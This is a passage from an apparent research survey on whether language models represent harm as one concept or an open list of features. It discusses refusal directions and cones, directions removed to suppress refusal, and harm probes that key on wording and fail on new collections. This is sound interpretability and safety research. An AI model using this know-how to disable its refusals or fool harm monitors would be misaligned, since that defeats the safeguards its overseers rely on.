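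Wittgenstein anticipated this proposal and dismissed it as playing with words. He wrote that one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlap of its fibres. Tsu thinks the proposal deserves a more charitable reading, which separates two kinds of disjunction. "The first game or the second or the third or the fourth" is true of all four games, but this is trivial because any collection of objects has such a property. "F1 or F2 or F3", where each F is a feature that games can have, is more substantial, and Wittgenstein might have denied that any such formula covers all games.

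A list of features can be applied to new cases, such as a fifth game that may have F2, while a list of past cases cannot. Suppose a learner counts a request as harmful if it involves either missing consent or loss and injury. If it had seen only examples of fraud, which have both features, it could then recognise self-harm and privacy violations. If it had seen only self-harm, it would have learned only about loss and injury, so it would recognise fraud but miss the copied files. In both cases it would also miss a request for help digging up the last specimens of a rare orchid, which many people would call harmful even though it injures no person and bypasses nobody's consent.

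The learnability reply therefore works against one version of the open-list view, on which a learner has only memorised cases, because a memorised list could not explain correct judgements about new cases. But the reply does not show that all the cases share one property in any interesting sense, because a learner could also judge new cases from a short list of recurring features.

Philosophers have proposed other ways to do this. Tsu cites Rosch's work on typical features and John Horty's work on defaults, which are rules that hold unless another fact overrides them. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A model might similarly treat copying files from a shared computer as suspect by default, but not when the files turn out to belong to the user. An exemplar classifier needs even less, since it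 sorts new cases by their similarity to stored ones.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that each of these methods still picks out a pattern. An exemplar classifier, for example, marks out a definite region of activation space, and the cases in that region all share the property of being in it. That is true, but in this sense every classifier picks out a pattern, even one that has memorised a million unrelated cases, so the claim becomes trivial. A network's full weights amount to a non-evaluative description of whatever it classes as harmful, and nobody would take that as proof that the network had a concept.

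Whether a disjunction counts as a pattern depends less on its length than on whether its alternatives recur. Three features that each appear in many unrelated cases are worth calling a pattern, but listing three hundred features that each appear in one case only repeats the list of cases. Philosophers have discussed how long a disjunction can be and still count as a pattern in the debate over whether morality has principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that supervenience guarantees some true generalisation connecting non-moral facts to moral ones. Both sides agree that this generalisation is not a moral principle, because it is massively disjunctive, includes irrelevant details and explains nothing.

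Tsu's example of jade is difficult for Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemical composition and structure. Both minerals have the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but that only repeats the list. If someone found a third attractive green stone, the chemistry of the first two would not determine whether it was jade.

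According to Tsu, Jay Garfield objects that people can learn a common property only if it is short and clear, and that nobody has produced one for games. This objection depends on human limits. A network with billions of weights can learn regularities too complicated for anyone to state, so a model could represent a common property of harmful requests even if philosophers never find a formula for it.

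The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses a more promising argument for a pattern, from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They argue that people could make reliable moral judgements in new circumstances only if a finite number of considerations mattered and interacted in regular ways. Critics reply that moral skill may work in a wide range of circumstances and still fail in utterly novel ones. An open list would fail in the same way, because it would extend to new mixtures of familiar considerations but not to a wholly new consideration.

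In later work, Pettit also distinguishes responding to a class from having a concept of it. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* begins with sensitisation, in which even a simple animal can be conditioned to respond to instances of a class. In Pettit's account, people become aware of the class as an abstract entity only by acting jointly with others. A model that sorts new requests correctly may have reached only sensitisation.

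A list of features is also easy for a network to store as a single direction. Suppose missing consent shifts an activation by one unit along a direction a, and loss or injury shifts it by one unit along a direction b at right angles to a. Scoring each request by its activation's dot product with a + b gives

- 2 for fraud,
- 1 for self-harm and 1 for the copied files,
- 0 for a request with neither feature.

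A cut-off at 0.5 turns this score into "a or b". A single direction that detects every known harm is therefore consistent with an open list, and looking for several directions at once gives more useful evidence.

### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues found their single refusal direction by subtracting averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead, starting from a random direction and adjusting it in small steps towards a chosen effect on the model. By their definition, adding more of a refusal direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

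They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N directions b₁ … b_N, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The cone they define contains every combination

c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_N b_N, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0.

With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. With three, it is the corner of a room, extended without limit. The numbers cᵢ cannot be negative because subtracting a direction might weaken refusal while the others strengthened it. Wollschläger and colleagues call the region a concept cone if every direction inside it meets their two conditions.

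Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped noticeably beyond four dimensions. They suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since each activation in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

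The edges of a five-dimensional cone may not be five separate alternatives, because perpendicular directions can all be similar to one other direction. For example, suppose a cone has four perpendicular edges, b₁ to b₄, and let t = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/2 be the direction through its middle. Each edge has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with t. If t were the only direction that mattered, adding any edge would move the activation along t half as far as adding t itself. All four edges would then cause refusals when added in large enough amounts, because each would move the activation along t.

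Removal is harder to explain this way. If an activation lies along t and a researcher removes its b₁ component, three-quarters of its extent along t remains. We would then expect the model to still refuse in many cases, but removing directions from the cones suppressed refusal. This is some evidence that the cones involve more than one underlying direction, though the calculation covers only one layer.

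Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different directions have different effects. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and, for each prompt, kept the one with the most effect. For small numbers of attempts, this changed the model's behaviour more often than an equal number of random re-runs with one direction. With more attempts, chance variation between runs dominated the result. The directions seem to be partly complementary, as we would expect if the category were an open list, but the experiment does not show whether each one corresponds to a particular kind of harm.

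### When directions at right angles interact

Within a single layer, perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other. If r and v have length 1 and r · v = 0, then removing the v part of an activation x leaves its r part unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x − (v · x)(r · v) = r · x

The next layer, however, uses the whole activation to compute what it adds, so the amount along r can depend entirely on the amount along v, even though the two directions are at right angles. Suppose the layer adds the amount along v to the amount along r whenever the amount along v is positive. If the activation starts with 1 unit along v and none along r, it will have 1 unit along r after the layer. If a researcher removes the v part first, the r part stays at 0.

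Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and measured how closely the activations for 128 harmful instructions aligned with each direction at each layer. Removing either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in the later layers. The angle between two directions at one layer therefore doesn't reliably show whether they belong to separate mechanisms.

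Their stricter test is *representational independence*. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

- the activation's cosine similarity with r is the same whether or not v has been removed, and
- its cosine similarity with v is the same whether or not r has been removed.

The comparison covers every layer, so it also captures indirect effects that pass through the rest of the network. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes in these similarities during the search, so the directions they found meet the definition approximately. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one such direction barely changed how strongly the difference in means appeared, and vice versa.

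Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for more directions, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of all the directions already found. Several affected refusal much more than random directions did, but the effect weakened as the search continued. The researchers suggest that either the search gets harder because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, or the models contain only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. The weakening alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

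In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together had more effect than removing fewer, with diminishing returns. This is further evidence that the mechanisms are distinct. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, as we would expect if they all reflected the same mechanism.

These results make it hard to maintain that refusal depends on only one direction, but they are much weaker evidence that models represent harm as a list of alternatives. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction on a mixture of harmful requests, so no direction is specific to one kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. A model could have four separate mechanisms that each respond to harm in general. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms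 could be.

### Two components for two kinds of harm

If the open-list view is right, different kinds of harm should lead to refusal through different mechanisms. In a 2026 online forum post, researchers reported finding at least two nearly perpendicular directions that control refusal for two different categories of harm in small open chat models of about nine billion parameters. They identified the directions with sparse autoencoders and intervened on them to check that they could steer each one separately.

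An angle this wide would put these components further apart than the kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared. But two categories are a small sample, and the forum report leaves out many details because the researchers were still preparing a paper. They had no good taxonomy of the sources of harm, so they chose their categories by common sense, and they suspect that the usual categories are themselves entangled.

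The two components also seem to differ in more than the kind of harm. One contains information about both the category of harm and vocabulary, while the other mostly concerns vocabulary and has a much weaker connection to the category. In the Gemma model, which has about 40 layers, the two directions were separable at layer 20, but interventions on one of them had their clearest effect between layers 25 and 31. The paper suggests that one component works at the level of concepts and the other closer to the choice of words. If so, the two directions might be different stages of refusing rather than two entries on a list of harms.

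The paper leans towards the view that refusal is a bundle of components fused together by training, though it acknowledges that other experiments separate refusal from harmfulness more convincingly. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet prove that components with different geometry have different causes. Wollschläger and colleagues' findings give a concrete reason for this doubt, because two directions can be perpendicular at layer 20 and still depend on each other by layer 31. Steering with each direction separately gives better evidence than the angle between them, but it shows only that the two have different effects. A single judgement that the request is harmful could still activate both.

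## The view that a shared core is joined by category-specific parts

A direction found from malware requests and one found from hate speech are usually related but not identical. Several research groups have concluded that models represent many kinds of harm or refusal with a shared core and parts specific to each kind. In the two most detailed studies, Joad and colleagues compare reasons for refusing, and Park and colleagues compare kinds of harm.

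### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues drew 11 sets of requests from four public test collections. Six sets concern safety or content policy: two broad sets of unsafe requests, and one each for hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern missing capability, one with requests for things the model cannot do, such as transcribing audio, and the other with "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two concern missing information and contain requests that are too incomplete or too indeterminate to answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

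For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They used three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and compared the directions with one another in Gemma. The similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but varied widely. The directions for hate speech and crime were the closest, at 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because two directions computed from different requests of the same kind usually had a similarity above 0.95.

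A clustering method that repeatedly merges the most similar directions produced two groups. One contains the six safety sets and XSTest, and the other contains the four sets about missing capability or information. The published similarities average about 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between them.

A set's source collection also seems to have some influence on its direction. One of the broad safety sets comes from a collection called CoCoNot, and its direction is closer to the one for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.72) than to the one for the other broad safety set (0.66). Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless requests, which makes them look more alike.

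Subject matter is a less likely explanation. A language model labelled the subject of each request without seeing which set it belonged to, and every set covered many subjects. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health in ten.

### The same refusals for different reasons

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. Their test set had 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Without steering, the model refused half of each group.

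With strong steering, every direction in Gemma raised both refusal and over-refusal above 90%. Ten of the 11 directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The exception in both models was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rate unchanged at about 50%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together.

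Some of this agreement comes from applying the directions at full strength. At 60% of that strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmless request, but the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse only 47% of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical only as the strength increases.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the models gave. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of doing so. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said it could not understand the question. Both reasons are absurd for this request, so they must have come from the steering.

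Joad and colleagues measured this by having a language model sort the steered answers to 25 harmful requests by the reason given. The table shows the most common result for five of the directions.

| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Capability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Unsupported | Capability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Capability (84%) |
| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
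| Indeterminate | Capability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Capability (80%) |
| Crime | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |

The pattern is strong in Gemma and much weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even for the humanizing direction. The category-specific parts may therefore matter less in some models than in others.

Joad and colleagues also changed the kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same. They had a language model rewrite each request to invite a different reason for refusing, then recomputed the direction. When they turned unsafe requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited capability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Turning the other kinds of request into unsafe ones had smaller effects, from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two of the six rewrites, both starting from unsafe requests, had no such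 effect. The researchers suggest that a model that recognises a harmful request will refuse it on safety grounds however it is phrased.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested Gemma on requests that it already declines, such as a demand to reveal its safety guidelines. When they added a direction computed from harmful and ordinary requests, words and phrases about danger or illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time. Random directions of the same size produced a rate of at most 2.16. The reverse experiment, which added a direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, with phrases such as "language model" rising from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Each figure comes from only ten requests, but the results suggest that a direction can affect the wording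 of a refusal separately from the decision to refuse, and that some directions affect the wording much more than others.

By removing directions, Joad and colleagues also showed that refusals due to missing capability or information depend partly on components that the safety direction does not capture.

### A shared core and a tail of features

To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues broke Gemma's activations down with sparse autoencoders of 16,384 features each. Each feature's score is the share of rightly refused requests on which it is active minus the share of harmless, answered requests on which it is active. A feature active on 24 of 32 refused requests and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Averaging the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for each kind produced a steering direction that raised refusal and over-refusal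 together. Random sets of ten features had much weaker effects.

They measured the overlap between kinds by listing the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists, and they call these features the core. The core is only about 5% of the autoencoder's features, but it would fill most of each list. The other listed features form a tail. They appear in only one or a few lists and relate to particular styles or subjects, such as the legal disclaimers that accompany refusals to give professional advice.

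These counts can't all be right. In the paper's own pairwise comparison at the middle layer, the lists for XSTest and for CoCoNot's unsafe requests share only 767 features, so all 11 lists can share at most 767.

A list of 1,000 features is also very long for this purpose. Khindkar and Povarova report that an autoencoder of the same size, at the same layer of Gemma, has about 91 active features per token. For any set of requests, the firing rates of all the features add up to the average number of active features, which would be about 91. The scores in a list of 1,000 can therefore average at most about 0.09, or about three requests in 32. Most of the listed features must separate refused requests from answered ones poorly, and some may never be active at all. Inactive features all score zero, and if the ranking broke ties in a fixed order, the same ones would appear in every list. The overlap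 may therefore considerably overstate the size of the shared core.

Joad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the requests that most strongly activated each of the top ten features and asked it to label the features. Several features recurred across kinds of refusal, but their labels changed with the requests. In the combined data, GPT-4 described one feature as responding to requests for messages that harm the public. In the data on missing capability, it described the same feature as responding to requests for unsupported media. The feature might simply respond to requests to produce content, in which case it would be shared without representing harm or refusal.

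*C-ΔΘ* (2026) provides evidence for a shared core using a different method. It scores internal units of Llama 3.1 8B by how much they contribute to refusing each of five kinds of harm, and keeps the top 20% for each kind. On average across pairs of kinds, 57% of the units selected for either kind were selected for both, compared with about 11% for two random selections of that size. The known chance level makes this overlap easier to interpret than the feature lists, but some of the overlap probably comes from units that help write an apology, which every kind of refusal needs.

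### Categories of harm without general harm

Subtracting what all harms share from a model's representation of a category such as hate speech might leave something still related to harm, or only the topic. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using their matched pairs for each of the 11 harm categories and another 100 pairs drawn about evenly from all 11.

From each category's pairs they computed a category vector v_c, using the activations at the last token of the request. From the mixed pairs they computed a general harm vector v_g in the same way. Let g be the general vector scaled to length 1, so that g = v_g / |v_g|. The remainder for a category is

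u_c = v_c − (v_c · g) g

The dot product v_c · g measures how far the category vector v_c extends in the general harm direction g. Subtracting that multiple of g from v_c leaves a vector at right angles to g. For example, if g is (1, 0) and v_c is (3, 4), the remainder is (0, 4). Park and colleagues repeated this calculation at every layer.

They then added each remainder to the activations for about 100 harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The correct answer was always no. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers to yes in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. Every remainder was scaled to the same length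 within each model, so the results for these last five categories help rule out the possibility that adding any vector of that length makes a request seem harmful.

The order of the categories was very similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because Qwen needed steering more than twice as strong before its answers changed much.

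The remainders could also make models refuse harmless instructions, but their ranking by this effect was less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 for the same pairs. The adult content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

Within each model, the remainders that made requests seem harmful also tended to cause refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. Qwen's remainder for hate and harassment was a striking exception. It raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals of only 1.0% of harmless instructions, while the remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points and caused refusals of 7.1%. With about 100 instructions, the gap in refusals is about six cases, but the gap in judgements of harm is far too large to be due to chance. Park and colleagues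 found consistent results with a second set of 100 instructions.

### How a perpendicular vector can raise general harm

Park and colleagues also tested how adding a remainder affects later layers. They added it to the activation at the last token of a harmless request, at one layer at a time, and measured the change in cosine similarity between activations at later layers and the general harm vectors at those layers. Most remainders raised this similarity more than did random directions that were also at right angles to general harm at the layer where they were added. The effect was usually largest when the remainder was added at the middle or later layers.

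A remainder is perpendicular to the general harm direction only at the layer where the subtraction took place. Later layers can link the two, as Wollschläger and colleagues found with perpendicular refusal directions. For example, one layer might represent an ethnic group and contempt separately, and a later layer might add to the general harm direction when both are present. Information specific to hate speech would then feed into the general harm direction.

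An increase in general harm for most categories is easier to explain if later layers combine information in a complicated way than if they only strengthen some categories more than others. The general vector is roughly the average of the 11 category vectors, so the 11 remainders, at their original lengths, add up to approximately zero. If later layers only rescaled and mixed the numbers, some remainders would have to lower general harm to offset those that raised it. A few large decreases could offset many small increases, so this does not rule out the simpler explanation.

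If remainders do turn into general harm, "a core joined by parts" is slightly misleading, because the parts would be inputs to the core. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for particular dangers activate a general harmful-request feature. But Park and colleagues' strongest intervention was 60% as long as the activation itself, so some of the effects they found may not occur with ordinary requests.

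### Would any data fit this description?

Any vector can be split into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it. The subtraction in Park and colleagues' formula would therefore produce a general part and a remainder even if harms had nothing in common.

Suppose that 11 kinds of harm have 11 category vectors, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, as in the purest form of an open list. Each vector still has a cosine similarity of 1/√11, or about 0.30, with their average. Subtracting the average from any one of them leaves a remainder of length √(10/11), or about 0.95. A researcher could call the average "general harm" even though the 11 directions are unrelated. Finding a core and parts is therefore evidence for the view only if the core is larger than an open list would produce, or has effects that an open list would not predict.

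A similar problem arose in earlier work on how models represent concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents a category such as "animal" as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, and relates the hierarchy of concepts to their geometry. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that random collections of concepts form the same shapes, which are almost unavoidable in a space with thousands of dimensions. The word vectors of an untrained model also formed these shapes after the transformation used in the first paper.

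Psychologists have argued for years about a model of mental disorders that also combines a shared core with specific parts. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* explains that this bifactor model relates every symptom to one general factor and to a specific factor that is uncorrelated with the general one. *Trust in close relationships revisited*, which applies the same kind of model to trust, warns that it has many adjustable parameters and tends to overfit. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a general factor exists.

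Another objection from psychology applies to Park and colleagues. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* argues that the general factor in these models usually represents one specific domain of mental disorder. The general harm vector is an average, and it could similarly lean towards one kind of harm. Illegal activity, malware, economic harm, fraud and privacy violation overlap considerably and together supply almost half of the mixed pairs. If the average leans towards crime, subtracting it would remove most of what makes fraud harmful but much less of what makes hate speech harmful. That would explain why hate and adult content leave the strongest remainders, and why the order is so similar across models that all used the same categories. It would not explain the weak remainders for political campaigning and financial advice, unless the models barely represent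 those requests as harmful. Recomputing the general vector with fewer crime categories would test this explanation.

The simplest version of the core-plus-parts view does make predictions that can fail. Suppose that each refusal direction, scaled to length 1, extends a distance λ along a single core, and that the rest of it is at right angles to the rest of every other direction. The cosine similarity between kinds i and j is then

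similarity = λᵢ × λⱼ

In Joad and colleagues' results, the broad safety set from the WildGuardMix collection has a similarity of 0.73 with crime. Because no λ can be greater than 1, the safety set's λ must be at least 0.73. Incomplete requests have a similarity of 0.69 with indeterminate ones, so their λ must be at least 0.69. The similarity between the safety set and incomplete requests should then be at least 0.73 × 0.69, or about 0.50, but the measured value is 0.13. One core with unrelated parts therefore does not fit all 11 kinds of refusal. Among the six safety sets, 14 of the 15 similarities pass the same check. A core for safety refusals is plausible, but a core for every kind of refusal would need further parts that only some kinds share.

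In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with an explicitly defined test. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if control over it improves as they add directions up to *t*, and then levels off. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, control over refusals of harmful requests levelled off at one direction. They also instructed the models to refuse everything and studied the resulting refusals of ordinary questions. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals fully, and the directions for safety refusals did not fully cover them either. The comparison is not perfectly even, because they computed the safety directions from requests and the general ones from refusing and agreeing answers.

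Another test is to remove the main harm direction and see whether a new classifier can still detect harm. Detection should fall to chance if that direction contains all the information about harm, but stay above chance if each kind of harm also has specific parts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran this test on four small chat models, scoring detection by the probability that a harmful request ranks above a harmless one. The result depended on how the activations were read. When the classifier used the highest value of each activation number across a request's tokens, the score fell from about 0.98 to 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When it used only the last token, counting those added by the chat software, the score after removal was still 0.780.

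Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found even more information left over. They trained probes for 55 narrow kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, such as employment scams and racial hate. In almost every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions, which looks like a very large shared core. But when they removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new probe was also highly accurate. With only ten harmful requests of each kind, many different directions may separate the harmful requests from harmless ones, so the new probes could be relying on incidental differences.

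The leftover information could be a second signal common to all the harms rather than specific to each one, because the second set of 55 probes also pointed largely in one direction. To test this, researchers could remove the main direction, train a new probe on fraud alone and test it on hate speech. The probe should succeed if there is a second general signal and fail if the leftover information is specific to each harm.

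## The view that classifiers pick up wording instead of harm

When researchers take harmful examples from one collection and harmless ones from another, a probe or direction can separate them by vocabulary, sentence form or length instead of harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for harmful requests rely mainly on wording. If this is right, some of the evidence that models have a general concept of harm, or a shared core, may come from differences between the collections.

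### Familiar data and new collections

Wang and colleagues gave each probe the activation at a prompt's last token in the model's last layer. They studied seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the first test, they mixed one collection of harmful prompts with one collection of harmless prompts and trained the probe on 80% of them. Its accuracy on the remaining prompts was above 98%.

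They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three collections not used in training. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy there is the share that the probe labels harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy there is the share that the probe labels harmful. The table gives the percentages for five of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

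| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |

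No probe caught more than 43.4% of the requests in either harmful collection, and larger models did not do consistently better.

The Gemma probe flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts but none of the harmful HarmBench requests, so at this cut-off it did worse than guessing. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. That could explain the result, since Dolly includes many questions while HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions.

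### Accuracy and AUROC

A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off score above which it classifies a request as harmful, and a cut-off that suits one collection of requests can work poorly on another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, set cut-offs at which probes caught 90% of the harmful requests in one collection. At the same cut-offs, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in a second collection, where such requests had lower scores.

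Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful requests that a probe catches against the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area under it is the same ranking score that AxBench uses, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one:

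AUROC = (harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request scores higher) / (all harmful–harmless pairs)

Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 5, and two harmless ones score 1 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. If every score fell by 10, AUROC would still be 0.75, but a cut-off at 2 would no longer flag any of the requests.

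Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, so badly placed cut-offs may explain some of the collapse on new collections. They probably don't explain all of it, because they would not account for why the Gemma probe preferentially flagged Dolly.

### Word counts and harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues tested whether wording alone could separate harmful from harmless prompts in the familiar collections. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how much more often its words occur in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. Using single words, pairs or triples of words, the classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. As with AxBench, word counts were nearly enough to separate the prompts, but this does not show that the probes relied on wording.

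To test this more directly, the researchers next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave the rewritten prompts to probes trained on the originals. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to between 8% and 37%.

The paper uses "accuracy" inconsistently. Its main text describes a collapse in accuracy on the rewritten prompts, but the table's caption says that the probes maintain high accuracy on them. The description of the set-up predicts that a probe that detected harm would have much lower accuracy on these prompts. That would make sense only if accuracy meant the share of prompts classified as malicious, in which case the low figures would suggest that the probes do detect harm. But Wang and colleagues later treat "benign" as the correct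 answer for a rewritten prompt, and their conclusion follows only if accuracy is measured that way. The 20.6% accuracy for Llama on rewritten AdvBench prompts therefore means that the probe still classified 79.4% of them as malicious.

GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns. The probes' accuracy on the AdvBench prompts rose from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama and from 24.4% to 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on typical ways of phrasing an instruction.

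This is good evidence that phrasing matters, but the recovery may have another explanation. The same kind of probe classified most harmful requests from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so it might classify almost any unfamiliar text that way, including GPT-4o's paraphrases. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would help separate the two explanations. Some of the rewrites may also be odd, because the researchers' instructions asked for replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

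### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest can help check whether a classifier is responding to wording instead of harm. It contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as figurative language, definitions and historical events, and 200 contrasting harmful prompts that reuse the alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. A classifier that responds only to "kill" would classify both the same way.

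Wang and colleagues' probes classified 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts as malicious. The researchers attribute these errors to trigger words. Sentence form may also have contributed, since many XSTest prompts are questions beginning with "how", a common form in collections of harmful requests.

### What the first layer already contains

Information available in a model's first layer probably reflects individual words more than the meaning of a whole request. By that point the model has moved information between tokens only once, so the activation at the last token likely holds little more than a blend of the words before it.

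In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B by training a linear classifier to identify ten kinds of harm, including violence, hate, illegal weapons and privacy violations. They used 10,583 harmful prompts for training and 982 for testing, and read the activation at the last token. For each kind, they measured the chance that a prompt of that kind scored higher than a prompt of another kind, then averaged the ten results.

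The average AUROC was 0.937 at the best layer, the 23rd of 28, but it was already 0.903 at the first. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, so the classifier was not just fitting noise. At the best layer, scores for the different kinds of harm ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate.

All the prompts were harmful, so this experiment tests whether a classifier can tell kinds of harm apart, not whether it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Requests about weapons tend to mention weapons, so we would expect the classifier to succeed early. The result matters more for the view that a shared core has category-specific parts, because much of the difference between kinds of harm may be topic. The matched pairs that Park and colleagues used reduce this problem.

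In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer studied, classifiers also separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward.

Harder comparisons seem to need later layers. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on two sets of English prompts. The easy set contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca, and the hard set contrasted the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, probes worked best at layer 13 on the easy set and layer 23 on the hard set. In Aya Expanse 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layers were 3 and 20. The exact layers may not mean much, because the best scores were all close to 1, but their order suggests that telling the XSTest prompts apart takes more processing than recognizing typical vocabulary.

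### Other layers, classifiers and tokens

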